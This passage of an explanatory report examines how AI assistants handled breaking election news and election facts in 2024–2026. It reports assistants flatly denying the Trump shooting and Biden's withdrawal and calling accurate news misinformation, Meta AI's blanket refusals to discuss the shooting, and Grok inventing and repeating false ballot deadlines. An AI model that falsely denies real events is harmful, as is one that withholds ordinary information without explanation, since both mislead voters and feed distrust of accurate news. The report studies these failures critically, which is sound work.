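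The fourth fault, calling the news of Biden's withdrawal misinformation, is the most harmful because it gives voters a reason to disbelieve accurate reports from other sources. A voter who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, and a voter who reads that Biden is still running will see the next headline contradict it.

Many people were already inclined to disbelieve the news. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) describes people dismissing real footage as fake after the shooting. Media Matters' *Biden suspended his campaign and right-wing media responded with conspiracy theories* reports that some right-wing commentators suggested Biden's withdrawal letter was forged. An assistant that denied either event would have appeared to give these claims independent support.

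The denials could also sound as though ChatGPT had checked the news. In a test by Business Insider that Širovnik quotes, ChatGPT answered that there was "no evidence or credible reports" of an attempt on Trump's life in Butler. Credible reports were easy to find, so the answer was probably based only on the model's training data.

A missing memory is sometimes good evidence that an event did not happen. How good depends on the date, as a standard rule of probability makes clear:

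odds that the event happened, given no record = odds beforehand × P(no record if it happened) ÷ P(no record if it did not)

Suppose someone asks a model whether a gunman shot at a presidential candidate several years before the model's training cutoff. If the shooting happened, the press would have covered it so heavily that the chance of finding no record in the training text might be 1 in 1,000. If it didn't happen, that chance is close to 1. A missing record therefore cuts the odds that it happened about a thousandfold, and the model is right to doubt the claim. For an event after the cutoff, the chance of finding no record is 1 whether or not it happened, so a missing record doesn't change the odds.

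ChatGPT's denial would have been reasonable only before the cutoff. Models may confuse answering before the cutoff with answering after it because they tend to treat the end of their training data as the present, as van Adrichem and colleagues found in smaller models. Nobody has shown that this happened inside ChatGPT in July 2024, but it would explain why the assistant sounded so sure.

Search can lead to the same mistake when it returns an old fact-check. On 3 July 2024, a post on Threads claimed that CNN had reported Biden's withdrawal and his replacement by his son Hunter. Czopek (2024), in *No, a July 3 CNN report did not say Joe Biden dropped*, correctly rated this false on 9 July for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which had debunked a similar rumour on 1 July. When Biden withdrew twelve days after Czopek's article, its headline still closely matched the question of whether he had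 dropped out, but the answer had changed. None of the tests shows an assistant relying on the article, but one that did would have given the voter a false denial that cited a reputable source.

Assistants with better search tools were still making this mistake in 2026. On 3 January, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine WIRED asked Perplexity and the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT blamed the confusion partly on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also got the event wrong, while Claude and Gemini got it right.

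WIRED attributed the errors to training cutoffs. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search. A single repeat can't rule out that ChatGPT did better because the news had had two days to spread, but Claude and Gemini answered correctly on the first morning, which supports the researchers' view.

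Perplexity gave a different reason: a spokesman said its system had flagged WIRED's question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power, which may have left it with old data. If so, a safeguard against abuse made the answer worse on a morning when many people were probably asking similar questions. Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but the date did little to keep readers from being misled, because the answer also attributed claims of his capture to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

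Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has found similar problems when testing assistants on claims it was about to check. It identified 39 major errors in the first five months of its 2026 testing. Some assistants gave the right answer days later, often citing the charity's articles, while others continued to give the wrong one. The charity chose claims that were already in dispute, so its count doesn't show how often assistants are wrong about ordinary news.

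### Meta's explanation for Meta AI

On 30 July, Meta published the fullest company account of that month's failures, *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024). In it, Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice president for global policy, explained why the company's assistant had refused to discuss the shooting and had sometimes denied that it happened.

Kaplan attributed the refusals to the confusion, conflicting information and conspiracy theories in the first hours after the attack, including claims that it had never happened. Meta therefore programmed the assistant to give a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information. The company later updated the replies, and Kaplan conceded that it "should have done this sooner".

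Kaplan wrote that in a small number of cases Meta AI had generated answers denying that the shooting happened. He called these answers hallucinations, the industry's word for made-up statements, and pointed out that models rely on training data from before such events. But Meta AI had been able to use real-time information from Google and Bing since April, as Axios' *Meta releases new AI models and updates AI assistant* (2024) reported at the time. The training data explains why the model had no information about the shooting, but not why the assistant didn't search for it.

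Meta AI also had newer information that week, since its deleted answer about Vance was correct and Trump chose Vance two days after the shooting. Kaplan doesn't explain how Meta AI came to deny the shooting when a block was supposed to stop it from answering any question on the subject. The block may have missed some wordings. When Gizmodo asked whether the assassination attempt was real, Meta AI described it accurately, but Meta may have updated the replies by then.

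Many users took the refusals as evidence of censorship. One post on X accusing the platforms of covering up the shooting received 2.7 million views, according to Širovnik. Trump called Meta's failures "another attempt at RIGGING THE ELECTION!!!", Business Insider reported. Širovnik found no evidence for these accusations, and Kaplan denied any bias. But Meta had deliberately blocked answers about an attack on one of the two main candidates and didn't explain why for more than two weeks. Users would have had less reason to be suspicious if the assistant had explained its refusals and linked to a news report.

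### Whether silence was prudent in the first hour

The case for holding back is strongest immediately after an event like the shooting. Zelly Martin defended Meta's refusals by arguing that false information can fill a data void before anyone has established the facts. X's assistant, Grok, which later also gave voters wrong ballot deadlines, showed the risk of answering without such caution. Columbia Journalism Review noted that AI-written summaries on X claimed the victim was Vice President Kamala Harris or an actor from *Home Alone 2*, a film in which Trump does appear. The AI Incident Database's *Grok AI Model Reportedly Fails to Produce Reliable News* also records that Grok misidentified the gunman. The summaries were quick because they drew on unverified posts.

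Biden's withdrawal was easier to confirm than a shooting, where witnesses can be mistaken about who was hit and the facts may take hours to establish. Whether a candidate is still running depends on the candidate's own decision, and Biden announced his in a signed letter from his own account. PolitiFact's *READ* (2024) reproduced the letter the same day. Biden soon posted a second statement endorsing Harris, and television networks interrupted their programmes to report the news.

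The false rumours of early July justified a few minutes of checking, but an hour was too long for an assistant that could search. An assistant needed to tell a real announcement from a fabricated CNN graphic, and someone could in principle have taken over Biden's account. But it could resolve most of that doubt by finding the letter and a report from a major news organisation. Copilot answered correctly almost at once, so this was possible with the technology of 2024.

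The defence of silence also doesn't apply to the many assistants that gave wrong answers. An assistant that couldn't confirm the news could have said that its information might predate a recent announcement and linked to current coverage. Perplexity's spokeswoman recommended trusted news outlets for breaking news and said that fewer than 3% of its searches concerned current events. Her advice is sensible, but a voter who has just read a confident answer has little reason to follow it.

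A temporary refusal also needs an end date. *Search interest for 'did Joe Biden drop out' is spiking* (Lake, 2024) reported that Google searches for the phrase spiked on Election Day, 5 November. Google Trends measures relative interest, so the spike doesn't show how many people were unsure. But people were still asking the question fifteen weeks after the letter, when an assistant answering from memory could still have named the wrong candidate.

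## Grok and the ballot deadlines of nine states

Within hours of Biden announcing his withdrawal on 21 July 2024, Grok, the assistant on Elon Musk's social network X, told users that it was too late to get on the presidential ballot in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. The deadline had not passed in any of them. The Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and the chief election officials of four other states quoted Grok's answer, "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election," in a letter to Musk on 5 August.

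The nine states have 138 of the 538 votes in the Electoral College, which elects the president. Biden won five of these states in 2020, and a Democrat missing from the ballot in those five would have had almost no chance of winning the presidency.

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *X’s AI chatbot ‘Grok’ spread misinformation about Minnesota’s ballots* (2024) also quotes Grok's claim that the ballots were "locked and loaded" and its warning that anyone "planning to run for president" in these states might have "missed the boat".

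### Why no deadline had passed

Biden had won the primaries, but the Democratic Party had not yet nominated anyone. Jindal and Sherman (2024) explain in the PolitiFact article *Post says there are 9 states where Biden’s name can’t be removed* that the party's delegates would choose a nominee at the convention of 19–22 August or in an online vote before it. A party then certifies its nominee by formally giving the name to each state's election office. In July, no state had Biden's name on its November ballot, so there was nothing to remove.

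The fact-checking site Lead Stories asked all nine states about the claim. *Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee* (Payne, 2024) reports that Washington gave its deadline as 20 August, Minnesota as 26 August and Indiana as noon on 10 September. Washington's deadline, the earliest of the nine, was still thirty days away when Grok answered.

Washington's deadline did fall before the end of the convention. A state spokesman told Jindal and Sherman that Washington would accept a letter from the party naming its replacement, and that both parties had used provisional nominations in 2020 for the same reason. Michigan law gives a party one business day after its convention ends. FOX43, a Pennsylvania television station, took this to mean 23 August, while Jindal and Sherman gave 26 August. An assistant that searched for Michigan's deadline could have found two dates, but both were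 a month away.

Grok's error didn't come from outdated information, unlike ChatGPT's error about North Carolina's mail ballots. Ohio and Alabama had recently moved their deadlines to avoid a clash with the convention, but even an answer based on their old deadlines of 7 and 15 August should have been that there was still time.

Grok's answer may mix up the deadlines for entering presidential primaries with those for the November ballot. All nine states had held their primaries by July, so the deadlines for entering them had passed. They had also passed in every other state, but the answer gave the nine only as examples. The phrase "planning to run" fits this explanation, because individuals enter primaries, whereas parties submit their nominees for the November ballot.

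### Why newer information would not have been enough

Most of the assistants that failed on 21 July didn't have the news that Biden had withdrawn. Grok's answer doesn't mention Biden, so it doesn't prove that Grok had the news. People were asking about ballots because he had left the race, and Grok was wrong about what his withdrawal meant for the ballot. An assistant with completely current news could have made the same mistake.

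A correct answer required knowing that Biden had withdrawn, that his party had not yet nominated anyone, and that the states would accept a nominee's name for at least another month. Only the withdrawal was new that day. A search that favours the latest posts would easily find news of it but could miss the older pages that explain how parties nominate candidates and when states need the nominees' names.

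At least one such page was easy to find. Birdwatch Archive (2024), a collection of the corrections that X users write for each other's posts, includes one from 30 June stating that no state's deadline had passed. The correction linked to a page in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, about replacing a presidential nominee. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote that the question about replacing Biden "wasn't a hard question", since he was not yet the nominee. That judgement is fair if the assistant could have consulted such a page, although it would still have had to pick the right deadline from several kinds.

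### Whether Grok copied the claim or started it

Grok could draw on current posts on X. The Decoder's *X's Grok now sends users to vote.gov* (2024) reports that Grok had repeatedly generated false news from these posts since April. In one case, it treated jokes about New York's mayor sending police to shoot an earthquake as a real event.

False claims about ballot deadlines had also been circulating on X for weeks. PolitiFact quotes a since-deleted post from early July claiming that deadlines had passed in Nevada and Wisconsin. Check Your Fact's *Have Democrats Missed The Deadline To Remove Biden From The Ballot* (2024) examines a similar post that added Georgia. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had drawn attention to these three states by suggesting it might sue there to stop Democrats from replacing Biden.

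Grok could have picked up the general idea from such posts, but they don't explain its list, which includes none of the three states. Georgia's absence is especially odd because the correction of 30 June gave its date as 9 July, the earliest in the country, which had passed by 21 July. FOX43 explains that the date did not apply to the major parties' nominees, but someone compiling a list from the earlier posts, or from a table of state dates, would probably have included Georgia.

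The list itself seems to have come from Grok. The Star Tribune reported that the office of Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, traced the misinformation to Grok. An Instagram post of the list also credited Grok. Payne fact-checked that post, as did Jindal and Sherman, and neither fact-check mentions an earlier version. Grok most likely produced the list when people on X were already making similar claims about other states, though an earlier post of the list could have gone unnoticed or disappeared.

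It's also unclear how Grok produced the list, because the screenshots and news reports don't show whether it searched or which posts or pages it retrieved. If it searched, it may have ranked unverified posts above official pages, a weakness that people who plant false stories can also exploit. Otherwise, the list came from what the model learned in training. X did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

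Grok kept repeating the claim until 31 July, which is harder to excuse than the first answer. State officials and fact-checkers had published the correct information by 23 July, so index lag can't explain the errors of the following week. Grok may have found posts on X that repeated its own answer and counted them as confirmation. No published evidence shows that this happened, but it is a risk for any assistant that searches the network where its users share its answers.

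### How screenshots outlasted the correction

Only paying subscribers to X could use Grok at the time, but the secretaries wrote that its false answer had reached millions of people through copies on several social networks. They didn't say how they arrived at that figure, so it is only a rough estimate.

The Instagram post reproduced Grok's list but went further than Grok's quoted answer by adding that these states could no longer remove Biden's name or add anyone else's. The post also left out the user's question and Grok's standing advice to verify its answers, so readers had less reason to doubt the list.

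By early August, news reports described the claim as being about Kamala Harris. Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024) reports that Grok told users she had missed the deadline in all nine states, but the answer quoted in the secretaries' letter doesn't name her. Grok may have named her in other answers, or reporters may have been describing what the list implied.

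Correcting Grok on 31 July changed its later answers but not the screenshots of its earlier ones. When a newspaper corrects an online article, anyone who follows an old link to it sees the new version. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer usually has no link to follow. Readers can ask Grok the same question, but if they get a different answer, they can't tell whether the screenshot was fake, X has fixed the error or Grok gives different answers each time.

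Social networks can attach corrections to the copies, but only one post at a time. On 28 July, an X user wrote a correction, called a Community Note, for a post that repeated the claim. In the note, preserved by the Birdwatch Archive, the user linked to several fact-checks and warned that people can't rely on AI such as Grok for accurate information. X displays a note only if enough users with differing views rate it helpful, and the note doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Meta, which owns Instagram, had its own arrangement with PolitiFact for checking posts.

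The false claim did not directly prevent anyone from voting, since the deadlines applied to parties and not to voters. It could have convinced some people that voting for the Democratic candidate in their state was pointless, but nobody measured whether it did. Simon was more worried about the next mistake, and asked the Star Tribune what would happen if Grok got something wrong that "hits closer to home for more voters". A false registration deadline would be an example.

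### What the secretaries asked for and what X did

Election officials first contacted X through the National Association of Secretaries of State, which Simon led. WTHR's *No, it is not too late to replace President Joe Biden’s name* (2024) reports that the association told X the posts were false. According to the Star Tribune, X's representative replied that the company planned to update Grok in August and that Grok already advised users to verify its answers. Simon likened this to a "shoulder shrug". The correction came sooner than X had indicated, but the secretaries don't say in their letter how X made it.

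X had already corrected the answer by 5 August, so the letter asked for a change that would cover future questions. The secretaries wanted Grok to direct anyone who asked about US elections to CanIVote.org, which their association runs. They pointed out that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to do this. Pennsylvania's secretary of the commonwealth and the secretaries of state of Michigan, New Mexico and Washington signed with Simon. WHYY's *Secretaries of state urge Elon Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024) notes that their counterparts in Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas did not sign, although all four states had told WTHR that the claim was false.

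X added a link later that month, but to Vote.gov, a federal website. Fernando (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* on 26 August that Grok now recommended the site for "accurate and up-to-date information" before answering election questions. The five secretaries welcomed the change and said that both websites could connect voters with their local election officials. The choice between the two sites would have made little difference to most voters.

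The larger weakness was that Grok still answered the question below the link. The link led to a reliable source, but a voter who kept reading could still see a false answer, and anyone sharing a screenshot could crop the link out. The Decoder reports that the link appeared when a question contained election-related terms. A question such as "Can Harris still replace Biden?" might not have triggered it, depending on which terms X had chosen.

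ChatGPT was also an imperfect model for X, since it had not always shown its own link in CBS News's June test. The Brennan Center judged referrals and similar measures "far from sufficient" but better than X's initial response.

Referring users to Vote.gov was also less useful for this question than for questions about polling places, because the site mainly helps people register and vote. Few voters need to know when a party must submit its nominee's name. Someone who wanted to check Grok's list would have had to look up nine separate deadlines with the state election offices. To prevent the original error, Grok needed to check each deadline with the state's election office before listing it, or tell the user that it couldn't confirm the date.

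## The same questions asked daily, with and without search

Most of the 2024 tests asked each question once or repeated it a few days later. When an answer changed, nobody could tell whether the cause was the news, an update to the model or chance. Cen and colleagues designed their study to separate these causes by asking the same twelve models the same questions almost every day. They began on 23 July 2024, two days after Biden's withdrawal, and stopped on 12 November, a week after the vote. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that they collected more than 16 million answers.

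### How the design separates news from model updates

The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an added phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 questions. They added 32 questions on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge to detect changes unrelated to the election.

Eight of the models answered from memory: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro with software that let them query Google, read the results and search again before answering. The twelfth model, from Perplexity, searched the web by itself. For comparison, the researchers sent the same questions straight to Google and saved the results, usually the first ten.

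Of the 573 questions, 158 had answers that the campaign should not have changed, such as the date of the election or a candidate's record before 2024. The other 415 questions, including those about recent stories and about which candidate voters trusted on the economy, had answers that could change with events.

A model without search receives no news, so if its answers change and stay changed, the developer has probably changed the model or its safeguards. When a model can search, a change only in its answers about events suggests that it has picked up news, while a change in its answers to other questions too suggests an update. These two causes can't always be separated, because a developer can also update a model in response to an event.

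To compare so many free-text answers, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the same model's average answer to that question:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the embedding of the day's answer and v is the average. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles, which means the texts have little in common. The distance measures change, not accuracy, so a model that gave the same answer naming Biden as the Democratic candidate every day until November would score 0.

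### Sudden shifts that left the answers out of date

Answers from models without search shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October shift has a known cause. OpenAI had switched GPT-4o from its May version to its August version, and the researchers were querying whichever version was current.

The 3 September shift is odd because it affected several Claude and GPT models at once, and two rival companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day. The researchers had also used fixed, dated versions of two of the Claude models, which should have kept them stable. A change in the researchers' own software might explain the shift better, since the study's Perplexity model also changed version that day. Cen and colleagues don't suggest this, and they found no clear cause for either September shift.

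The changes in wording were small. Before 3 September, one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about the popular vote included the claim that Harris "is not currently the Democratic nominee". A typical answer afterwards was that "it's not confirmed that Harris and Trump will be the nominees". This was less definite but still wrong, because Harris had won the nomination four weeks earlier, on 5 August.

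Models without search also presented old information as current. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably, "based on current polling trends". Its training cutoff was in April, and it could not look up polls. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for recent stories about Biden, it gave his age as 80 in one answer, although he had turned 81 in November 2023, and described the campaign as still at an early stage in another.

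Gemini's answers varied from day to day even though the researchers had set its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. Claude 3 Haiku's answers varied less. Cen and colleagues couldn't explain the variation. Because answers can vary in this way, a changed answer on a second try, like those CBS News received from ChatGPT, is weak evidence that a company has fixed an error. Cen and colleagues also report gradual drift, but the examples in their main text show only sudden shifts and irregular variation.

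The added phrases changed the answers too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet emphasised different points about the healthcare debate to a user who claimed to be a Republican than to one who claimed to be a Democrat. Gemini was the most sensitive to such phrases. For most of the models, the phrases changed answers about the candidates more than answers about the election process.

### What changed when the same model could search

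Search gave Gemini 1.0 Pro the new candidate's name but did not keep its answers consistent with the date. The researchers asked which candidate voters thought would handle the economy best. On 14 August, the version without search cited "a recent poll" in which 40% chose "the Democratic candidate", whom it did not name. The version with search named Harris, but in the days before 15 September it described the election as "still a long way off", when it was about seven weeks away. Similarly, Van Adrichem and colleagues found that telling models the year hardly changed their verb tenses.

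Over the next few days, the version with search alternated between saying that voters preferred Harris and saying that they were split. Polls disagree, so each answer may have matched a page it had found. A voter who asked only once would not have known that the answer depended on the day.

Answers from the versions with search often varied more from day to day than those from the same models without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed steadier with search, but this came from a flaw in an otherwise well-designed test. To save money, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens, roughly 95 words. The versions with search often began by restating the question and ran out of space before answering it. These openings resembled one another, so they were scored as stable. A shift in mid-October in the answers of GPT-4o with search may also have come from an increase in unfinished answers.

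*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) provides better evidence on search, using part of the same dataset. It compares the models' predictions of how many voters would tell exit pollsters that they viewed Harris or Trump favourably with five national polls taken between July and October. All nine model versions that gave usable numbers overestimated Harris's favourability on average, by 10–40%. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%, although the polls were close to even. The errors for Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll.

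Versions with search changed their predictions more often but were not consistently closer to the polls. For Harris, this finding is based on only two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Gemini without search refused to answer. The models also had to predict a future exit poll, not report the latest survey. Even so, a model that had found and used a current poll should not have predicted 80%.

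Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had less information about Harris, who had just entered the race, than about Trump, whom the press had covered heavily for a decade. That would explain the errors of models without search, but search should have supplied at least some of the missing information.

### Candidate ratings before and after Harris's nomination

The researchers also asked which candidate was the most "trustworthy", the most "divisive" and so on for a list of traits. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then scored how strongly each answer pointed to Trump, Harris, Biden, someone else or nobody. For every trait, "someone else" and "nobody" together received more than 40% of the total score, mostly because models declined to choose.

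Cen and colleagues compared the ratings up to 5 August, the day of Harris's nomination, with later ratings. Biden's relative score fell for every trait except "incompetent". Harris gained most of what he lost on "charismatic", "compassionate" and "likable", while Trump gained most of it on "competent", "decisive" and "trustworthy". Over the whole period, Biden outscored both on "diplomatic" and "principled", although he had left the race before the study began.

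The averages can't show that the models were catching up with the news, because eight of the eleven models they combine had no search and could not have learned of the nomination. The later period also lasted 99 days, against 14 for the earlier one, and included all three sudden shifts. Cen and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't causal.

A better estimate would use the version without search as a control:

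effect of news ≈ change in ratings with search − change in ratings without search

An update that affected both versions equally would then cancel out. The published data would allow this calculation for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro, but Claude's unfinished answers would be of little use.

### Scoring the answers for accuracy

Cen and colleagues did not score the election answers for accuracy, so their study gives no error rate for any model. But they published the answers with their dates, and other researchers could check them.

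One of the daily questions was how the vice-presidential picks would affect the election. Harris chose Tim Walz on 6 August, so the time until his name appeared in the answers of a model with search would roughly measure its delay. The same model's answers without search would show what it could produce from training alone. The saved Google results would show whether a page about Walz was already available, which would help to distinguish a lag in the search index from the model's failure to use the page.

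The data would be less useful for studying answers about voting logistics, because only 16 of the 573 basic questions concern the election process, while 274 ask for predictions of results or exit polls. Data collection also began too late to record the first hours after Biden's withdrawal.

Cen and colleagues would have preferred to test the companies' apps instead of APIs, but the apps limited the number of questions, and earlier chats could have influenced later answers. The instructions asked the models for no more than 100 words, which left little room for caveats or links. All the models predated July 2024, and only Perplexity's had built-in search. Assistants in 2026 search with their developers' own tools, so the results for the improvised search versions may not apply to them.

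Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Kulp that there should be a study like this for every US election. This one cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

### Three smaller tests that counted errors

Other researchers did score answers in 2024, but on far fewer questions. Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024), of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, tested three assistants before the UK general election of 4 July and reported the results in *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*. Proof News' *AI Models Generate Misinformation about Presidential Candidates* reports a test of claims about Harris and Trump. GroundTruthAI, a data analytics firm, tested five models in May. Its results are available here only second-hand, from an article in The Federalist, a conservative magazine. The article, *How AI Chatbots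 Are Already Interfering In Elections* (2024), quotes NBC News.

| Test | Date in 2024 | Questions | What the testers used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | 24 June–3 July | 100 on the UK election | ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity and Gemini as consumer products | ChatGPT 78% correct, 13% partly correct, 8% wrong; Perplexity 83%, 4% and 13%; Gemini answered only 10 questions |
| Proof News | August | More than 30, mostly on false claims about Harris | Five models through APIs | About 30% of answers not accurate |
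| GroundTruthAI | 21–31 May | 216, some repeated, for 2,784 answers | Gemini 1.0 Pro and four GPT models | 27% of answers wrong |

These rates measure different things. Simon and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it got the main point right, even if it had a small error elsewhere. The officials in the January test of the AI Democracy Projects counted any false claim against an answer. The ranking of the two assistants in the UK study also depends on the scoring. Perplexity had more fully correct answers, but ChatGPT had fewer plainly wrong ones.

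The choice of questions probably helped the assistants in the UK test. Of the 100 questions, 48 concerned claims that fact-checkers had examined, so the right answer was often already on the web. ChatGPT cited Full Fact more often than any other site. There may be no fact-check that answers an ordinary question about a local candidate.

Newer assistants still make many errors. In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers to election questions from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That is higher than the 27% GroundTruthAI found, but the questions and scoring differed, so the difference doesn't show that assistants have become worse.

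Some of the wrong answers in the UK test came with sources. ChatGPT listed Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, although John Swinney had replaced him in May. Yousaf was leader at GPT-4o's training cutoff in October 2023, so the answer was stale. But ChatGPT gave links, so it had apparently searched. It may have read an old page or filled in from memory what the pages left out.

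Perplexity also cited sources when it listed the candidates for Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney, a new Welsh constituency, but only one name was right. Another belonged to a man who had stood in the old Blaenau Gwent seat in 2019 for a different party, and the rest seem to have been invented. Elsewhere in the test, Perplexity cited a website that lists candidates by postcode, so it could reach at least one suitable source.

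Proof News found both outdated and invented answers. All five models it tested answered that no one had shot Trump, and only GPT-4's answer included a note about its knowledge cutoff. Meta replied, much as it had to the January test, that Meta AI answered the same question correctly. An answer from GPT-4 also suggested that Harris had voted for a budget law in 2011, six years before she entered the Senate, an error that a later cutoff would not have prevented.

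No model in GroundTruthAI's test could correctly state how many days remained until the election, a number that fell from 168 to 158 during the test. The models could have learned the election date in training, but they also needed the current date, which an API request doesn't normally include. The model names suggest that GroundTruthAI used APIs. If so, adding the date to the instructions would have supplied the missing fact without a search, though the models would still have had to do the subtraction.

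## Lists of candidates before the 2026 primaries

States United found no factual errors in the 402 answers it collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in January and February 2026. In May, Forum AI found at least one error in nearly 36% of the answers it checked. The two tests used different questions and assistants, and they probably also differed in what they counted as an error. States United classed a list that left out a candidate as incomplete, not inaccurate, and most of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left out names.

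### How the error rate fell to zero

The researchers put standard questions to the products that voters use and checked the answers against official state websites. They counted an answer as inaccurate if it contained even one wrong claim. In September and October 2025, they collected 497 answers in six states to three questions: how to register, when the primary is and when the general election is. They found errors in about 23 of ChatGPT's 281 answers (8.2%) and about 15 of Google's 216 (6.9%).

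The second round covered only Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania but added questions about polling places, mail voting, vote counting and candidates. The researchers used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in. They used Google both in a private browser window and through an account with a browsing history of sites that cast doubt on election results.

Many of the 402 answers from this round could not have been wrong, because partway through Google began showing only lists of links instead of written summaries. States United doesn't give the number of answers of each type, but its percentages and averages fit 160 answers from ChatGPT, 81 written summaries from Google and 161 lists of links. If these counts are right, the finding of no errors is based on about 241 answers. True error rates of up to about 2% for ChatGPT and 4% for Google would still be compatible with that finding.

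At the first round's rates, those 241 answers would have contained about 19 errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. But the second round dropped North Carolina, Nevada and Wisconsin, and States United doesn't break down the earlier errors by state. If most of them came from those three states, the rate could have fallen a long way without the assistants improving. It is also unclear what the errors were. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* cites wrong candidates and false guidance on polling sites as examples of errors from 2025, but the first round had no questions about either.

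The correct answer to one question, the date of Arizona's primary, changed during the second round. On 6 February, Governor Katie Hobbs signed a law that moved the primary from 4 August to 21 July, according to *Arizona 2026 General Election*, a page on The Green Papers, a site that tracks American elections. The lack of recorded errors could mean that the assistants picked up the new date quickly, or that the researchers asked before the change. States United doesn't say when it asked ChatGPT this question.

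### How often names were missing

The researchers asked who was running for governor, attorney general and secretary of state. They marked an answer incomplete if it left out a known declared candidate. The table gives the share of incomplete lists among written answers, first by assistant and then by state.

| Office | ChatGPT | Google's summaries | Arizona | Michigan | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
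| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% | 100% | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% | 77.8% | 11.1% | Not reported |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% | 66.7% | 11.1% | Not reported |

These percentages come from very few answers. The percentages for governor are consistent with 16 of 18 lists from ChatGPT and 4 of 9 from Google, with nine lists for each state. ChatGPT's rate is high even allowing for the small sample, but the comparison with Google is weaker. Google's summaries came from late January and a few days in February, so the field of candidates may have differed between the two assistants.

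States United writes that Arizona "drove most of the incompleteness". On the same reconstruction, this is true of the three offices together, where Arizona accounts for 22 of 35 incomplete lists, but not of governor alone, where it accounts for 9 of 20. In the other states, 11 of the 18 lists for governor were incomplete, so Arizona's unusually busy race can't be the whole explanation.

### Who was running in Arizona

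The number of candidates for governor of Arizona depended on the definition of a candidate. States United counted at least nine who had declared. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Here's who's running for governor in Arizona* (2025) reported that 15 people had filed statements of interest with the state by 3 June 2025. A person must file this statement before collecting petition signatures, but it is not a formal declaration of candidacy, as the station had explained in *Arizona Republican Congressman Andy Biggs files statement of interest for governor's race*.

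Ballotpedia's *Arizona gubernatorial and lieutenant gubernatorial election, 2026* listed only six candidates in mid-January. Ballotpedia counts people as candidates if they have registered with a campaign finance agency or appear on a government's list of candidates. An assistant that copied all six names would still have failed States United's test of completeness.

The field of candidates also changed during the test. Two Axios articles, *First Independent Party candidate enters AZ governor race* (2026) and *Republican Karrin Taylor Robson suspends Arizona governor campaign* (2026), report an entry and an exit sixteen days apart. The Arizona Capitol Times reports a change in the race for secretary of state.

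| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on a page from mid-January |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Hugh Lytle, a health care entrepreneur, enters the race for governor | One name is missing |
| Early February | Gina Swoboda, the state Republican chair, moves from a race for Congress to the one for secretary of state | Two lists are wrong |
| 6 February | The new law moves the primary to 21 July | The primary date is wrong, as is the filing deadline, now 23 March instead of 6 April |
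| 12 February | Karrin Taylor Robson, a Republican, suspends her campaign for governor | One name should no longer be there |

Arizona's official filings were of limited use in those weeks. According to the Arizona Secretary of State's *How to Run for Office*, candidates for state office who use public campaign funding could file from 1 January, but everyone else had to wait until 21 February. Lytle announced his campaign and Robson ended hers before 21 February.

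Robson's exit doesn't appear in the later record either. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Write-In and Withdrawn Candidates* (2026), revised on 2 June, lists "none" under withdrawn candidates, probably because she had never filed the papers to become an official candidate. A voter who relied on that document would not have learned that she had been one of the three main Republicans in the race.

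The same document shows that candidates kept entering the race after the ordinary filing deadline. It lists three Green Party write-in candidates for governor, whose names voters must write on the ballot themselves. Write-in candidates for the primary had until 22 May to file.

### How an accurate page becomes a stale list

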